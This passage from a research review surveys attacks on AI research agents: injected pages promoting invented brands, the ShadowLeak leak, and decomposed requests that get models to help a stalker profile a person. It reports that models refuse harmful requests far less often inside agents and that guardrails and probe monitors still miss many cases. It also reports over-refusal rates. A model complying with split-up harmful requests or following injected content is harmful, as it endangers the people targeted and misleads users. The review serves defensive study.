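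The team also switched off the models' thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Bi and colleagues, who studied a different attack, tested two models with and without thinking. With the standard prompt, thinking reduced the rate at which Kimi-K3 endorsed invented brands from 47.8% to 38.1%, and Qwen3.8-27B's rate from 50.3% to 34.2%. Thinking would probably help against an invented criterion too, but it seems unlikely to eliminate the problem.

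The effect of using invented products is less certain. A model trained on years of text about a real brand may be harder to sway, which would weaken the attack. But a newly launched product has no such text to learn from, and new products are what people most often need to research. The ordinary pages also came from one consistent set of scores, and without an attack every model got every answer right. Real reviews disagree with each other, which can make the best product less obvious and perhaps easier to displace.

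Luo and colleagues wrote both the new attack and the older ones they compared it with. The instruction they injected was one sentence at the end of a page, so its failure is weak evidence about more carefully designed injections such as ShadowLeak. They also tested their own defence, but their account of it is more believable because they designed and published the attack that largely defeats it. The comparison between promotion and agenda seeding is probably the most reliable result, because both attacks used the same number of pages and were tested with the same models and competing sources. The exact rates could change a good deal with a larger collection or a commercial agent.

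### What 34 studies leave out

The experiment grew out of a survey in which the team classified 34 studies of attacks on search and research agents and related systems. Nineteen of them first appeared in 2026. A study can count in several rows of this table:

| Subject | Studies |
|---|---|
| **Stage of research** | |
| Evidence integration | 19 |
| Retrieval | 17 |
| Report writing | 17 |
| Planning | 9 |
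| **What the attacker can do** | |
| Publish new pages | 23 |
| Edit existing pages | 3 |
| Insert entries into search results | 2 |
| Control a search service, tool or subagent | 0 |
| **Harm other than false or harmful content** | |
| Leaked private information | 4 |
| Wasted computing or loss of service | 1 |

None of the nine studies of planning examined whether someone could promote a product by influencing the agent's queries, so the team chose that question for its experiment.

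The lack of research on search services and tools is more worrying, because a malicious or compromised service or tool could replace a page without editing anything on the public web. Attacks that run up the user's bill have received almost as little attention. Agent-Fence, the only study that covers them, rated them the highest risk of the 14 kinds of attack it examined.

The counts are a rough guide, partly because the survey excluded vendors' blog posts. ShadowLeak therefore doesn't appear among the four studies of leaked information, although it is one of the few demonstrations on a commercial product.

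The survey also undercounts studies that tested a defence. It lists 14, but there are at least 16. It leaves out Jeong and colleagues, who tried decoy searches and shorter lists of websites, and Zhu and colleagues, who tested checks before and after the research.

Few of these studies tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it and adapted. Such adaptation can matter a lot. In the tagging experiment, a second website removed most of the defence's benefit. Luo and colleagues propose that researchers work with the companies to test commercial agents in a controlled copy of the system, which would avoid exposing the public to false pages.

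## Harmful requests put to research agents

A user may ask a research agent for something dangerous, so the agent can do harm even when its sources are honest and it follows its instructions. Developers train language models to refuse such requests, and in chat this works fairly well. Several studies have found that the same models refuse less often when they run inside a research agent.

### Why the same model may go along

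A chatbot would probably refuse to help the stalker from the first section find supplier B's sales director. A research agent splits the request into separate searches, such as for her career, her hobbies and mentions of her in local news. A recruiter might ask for any of these, so a subagent that receives only one of them has little basis for refusing.

The agent's standing instructions also present every request as a task to complete. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared five models in eight set-ups and found that they refused less often once they could retrieve documents. The paper suggests this is probably because instructions to search, fetch and summarise direct a model towards finishing the task instead of judging it. A safety reminder in the prompt helped, but rarely restored the original refusal rate.

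The danger becomes obvious only when the report puts everything about the sales director on one page. By then the model's task is to write up the findings rather than decide whether anyone should look for them.

A model may also refuse a request in writing but still act on it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant page. In a third of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal. Mistral-7B, by contrast, fetched the page for only 8% of the requests but gave a harmful answer from memory to another 60%. Testers therefore have to check both what an agent does and what it writes.

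### Agent reports compared with chat answers

In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, posted in October 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues gave models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test, both directly and through WebThinker, an open-source research agent. They later added newer models to the study.

They measured the results in three ways. A judge model decided whether each response was a refusal. A program checked whether the response contained typical refusal phrases. A harm score called DeepREJECT rated how far the response complied, served the user's purpose and supplied valuable knowledge. Each cell gives the chat result, then the agent result:

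| Model | Not a refusal, according to the judge | No refusal phrase | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker-32B | 1% → 63% | 19% → 52% | 0.01 → 2.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 1% → 43% | 2% → 73% | 0.00 → 1.99 |
| QwQ-32B | 0% → 42% | 7% → 49% | 0.01 → 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% → 32% | 7% → 87% | 0.01 → 1.73 |
| DeepResearcher-7B | 1% → 22% | 19% → 89% | 0.00 → 1.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% → 20% | 10% → 55% | 0.01 → 2.13 |
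| Qwen2.5-72B | 1% → 10% | 16% → 77% | 0.01 → 1.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% → 10% | not reported | 1.69 → 1.99 |

Every model refused less often as an agent, but the size of the change depends on the measure. For Qwen2.5-72B, 77% of the reports contained no refusal phrase, yet the judge counted 90% of them as refusals. The phrase check can miss refusals because a long report can decline a request in unusual words. The paper's headline comparison, 7% against 49% for QwQ-32B, comes from the phrase check. The judge's figures are probably more reliable, and they still show refusals falling by between 9 and 62 percentage points.

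The harm score is harder to interpret. According to the judge, GPT-5.4 refused every request in chat, but it scored 1.69, while the other models scored about 0. One possible reason is that OpenAI trains its GPT-5 models to give "safe-completions", which offer whatever safe help they can, and the harm score gives credit for knowledge. Chen and colleagues cite GPT-5.4's score of 1.99 as an agent as a sign of significant vulnerability, but that is only 0.30 higher than its chat score.

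The choice of agent also matters. With QwQ-32B in another agent, MiroFlow, the judge's figure was 16% instead of 42%. These results all come from plain requests. When the team tried to get around refusals, the figure for QwQ-32B in WebThinker reached 95%. For commercial products, the team gives only examples from Gemini Deep Research, so the study doesn't show how often any such product would comply.

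### Which part of the agent makes the difference

Chen and colleagues then added the parts of the agent to QwQ-32B one at a time. Giving the model a research role raised the share of requests it answered from 7% to 16%. Web access brought this to 19%, and long examples to 23%. The complete multi-step process brought it to 42%, the largest single increase, which supports the idea that splitting up the work weakens refusals. (The 7% probably comes from the phrase check, since the judge found no such answers in the main test.)

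Without web access, the complete agent complied with harmful requests about as often as with it, but its harm score fell from 2.31 to 1.71. Much of the harmful content evidently came from the model itself.

The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model represented material as harmful and whether it was tending toward refusal. The harm signal was weak or unsteady during the searches. It was clear during the writing, but the refusal signal stayed low. So the model apparently represented the material as harmful but still wrote the report.

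*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that safety tests of a model alone are not valid evidence about the safety of a research system built on it. The table supports this, since almost all these models looked safe in chat.

### Training for search, and for safety

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, tested whether reinforcement learning for search, which usually rewards only the final answer, weakens a model's earlier safety training. They trained three Qwen models and one Llama model to answer factual questions by searching, then gave the models harmful requests.

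Training barely changed the refusal score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which went from 91.8% to 92.5%. But when a test made the models search before they could refuse, the safety of the trained models' queries was up to 69.6% lower than that of the original models, and the safety of their answers was up to 31.8% lower. The original models more often turned a harmful request into a harmless query, for example about the legal consequences of money laundering, while the trained models tended to search for what the user had asked, several times in a row.

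Over 200 training steps, the models' accuracy rose as the safety of their searches fell. Yang and colleagues explain this by the reward, which favours queries that closely match the question. That is a good habit for trivia and a bad one for a request to launder money. They then added a penalty:

*reward* = *r* − *λ* × max(0, cos(*h*, *d*))

Here *r* is the reward for a correct answer, *h* is the model's internal state as it begins a query, *d* is the direction in which that state moves when a query is harmful, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The penalty restored the original level of safety with little loss of accuracy and 0.3% more computing. However, the original level was not high. In one test, apparently under the same condition, the original Qwen model scored 36.1 out of 100 for the safety of its queries. The team did not test the penalty against someone trying to defeat it.

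Zhan and colleagues trained a model for safety and usefulness together. Their method, SafeSearch (unrelated to Dong and colleagues' benchmark), mixes about 79,000 factual questions with 12,204 harmful instructions. The model is rewarded for answering a factual question correctly. For a harmful instruction, it gets a higher reward for a safe response that offers some legitimate help than for a bare refusal, and a penalty for an unsafe response. Each safe search query also adds a small reward, and each unsafe one adds a larger penalty.

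These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| System | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | Harmful responses, WildTeaming | Correct answers, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 14.3% | 81.7% | 19.7% |
| Search agent, no extra training | 27.3% | 83.9% | 28.1% |
| Search agent trained only for correct answers | 36.3% | 87.3% | 38.3% |
| Search agent trained with SafeSearch | 0.2% | 1.9% | 39.8% |

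WildTeaming consists of requests that people have disguised to get past refusals. The training instructions came from the same collection, so the improvement on WildTeaming may overstate the benefit of the training. The fall in harmful responses on StrongREJECT is better evidence that the training works. A smaller 3-billion-parameter model improved less and still gave harmful responses to 15.0% of StrongREJECT requests and 48.9% of WildTeaming requests.

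After training, the helpfulness of safe responses, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 2.24 to 2.65 on StrongREJECT but fell from 2.88 to 2.16 on WildTeaming. When Zhan and colleagues removed both the reward for helpfulness and the reward for safe queries, the model was about as safe but scored only 1.61 and 1.38 for helpfulness on the two benchmarks, respectively, because it mostly refused. The trained agent also stopped searching in response to most harmful requests, and on StrongREJECT its search rate fell from 68.6% to 4.9%. The team checked that it still answered trivia, but not whether it now refuses legitimate research on sensitive subjects, which is where a user would notice the drawback of the training.

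The two studies disagree about how much search training itself contributes to harmful responses. The table shows results for one training algorithm, PPO. With another, GRPO, training only for correct answers lowered harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 27.3% to 20.0%. Yang and colleagues, however, found GRPO more damaging than PPO. Both teams used small models and fairly simple search agents, so neither result is strong evidence about the training of commercial products.

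### Checks at every stage

A company that cannot retrain its model can put checks around it. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepResearchGuard, which uses a separate model to check the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the finished report. DeepResearchGuard stops the run for severe problems, edits the text for milder ones, and refers uncertain cases to a person.

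The team tested it on 828 requests, including harmless ones written to resemble harmful ones:

| Model running the research | Problem requests handled safely, without → with checks | Harmless requests refused, without → with checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% → 54.0% | 4.0% → 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 32.4% → 53.7% | 13.7% → 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.4% → 61.0% | 13.5% → 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.7% → 58.1% | 15.2% → 6.6% |
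| GPT-5 | 47.3% → 57.4% | 15.7% → 6.2% |

The average gain was 16.5 percentage points, but the system still failed on about two-fifths or more of the problem requests. The test also includes garbled and oversized requests, so these figures cover more than dangerous research.

About 6% of harmless requests were refused. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary business questions, because the harmless requests in the test were meant to look suspicious, but it might be higher for a toxicologist or a security researcher. The checks reduced wrongful refusals for four of the five models, perhaps because the system can edit a doubtful request instead of rejecting it.

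With o4-mini, checking the user's request produced more than half of the gain. Checking the plan added 3.4 points, checking the sources 1.7 and checking the report 3.6. Even the best model detected only about a third of the bad sources, and the check on the finished report missed between 41% and 61% of harmful reports.

Chen and colleagues got a larger reduction by using their harm probe as a monitor that examines each stage and stops the run after six warnings. On StrongREJECT, the share of requests that WebThinker answered fell from 42% to 5%. They did not measure how many harmless research runs the monitor would stop, and they warn that the number could be high. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of closed products don't have.

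### What OpenAI reported about its own agents

In its February 2025 system card for deep research, OpenAI acknowledged that browsing could lead the model to give a "level of detail that our models would not otherwise provide". One outside tester used the model to find the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI responded with more refusal training, monitoring for abuse, and a blocklist to protect personal information.

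Testers also tried to get risky advice from several models, such as help planning an attack. They ranked deep research as safer than GPT-4o in 59% of comparisons, but o3-mini came out slightly ahead of deep research. All the models could browse, so the exercise doesn't show what browsing adds.

OpenAI rated deep research's biological and chemical risk as medium. It found that deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which NTI's *Risky Business* describes as a combination of deep research and a tool that operates websites. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as high risk in this area and activated stronger safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It made the same choice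 for GPT-5's reasoning model.

### What an agent adds to public information

A determined person could find much of what these agents report with a search engine. Counting refusals doesn't measure how much difference the agent makes. In the sales director example, it could make a large difference because most of the work is collecting the facts. It may make less difference for a dangerous laboratory procedure, where finding the text may be easier than carrying it out.

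Researchers can measure the difference by giving the same tasks to people with and without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this with 57 novices and biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI group could use several chat models, as well as Gemini Deep Research once an hour, but the study did not measure Deep Research's effect separately.

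In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on tasks that model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled estimate suggests it did 1.4 times as well as the internet group on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished, too few for the trial to detect a moderate effect on completion.

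The laboratory results suggest that better answers on a screen do not translate directly into practical ability. But both studies used models from 2025, and current models would probably help more.

Neither study isolates the effect of the research agent. To do that, researchers could give one group a search engine, a second group a chatbot with search, and a third group a research agent that runs on the same model as the chatbot. All three would have the same time for harmless stand-in tasks. Experts who did not know which group produced each result would check the results and count errors, because a detailed report can get a high harm score even if its instructions would not work. The difference between the second and third groups would show what the agent adds. A version for stalking could use volunteers who agree to let strangers look them up, and count the correct facts each group collects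 in an hour.
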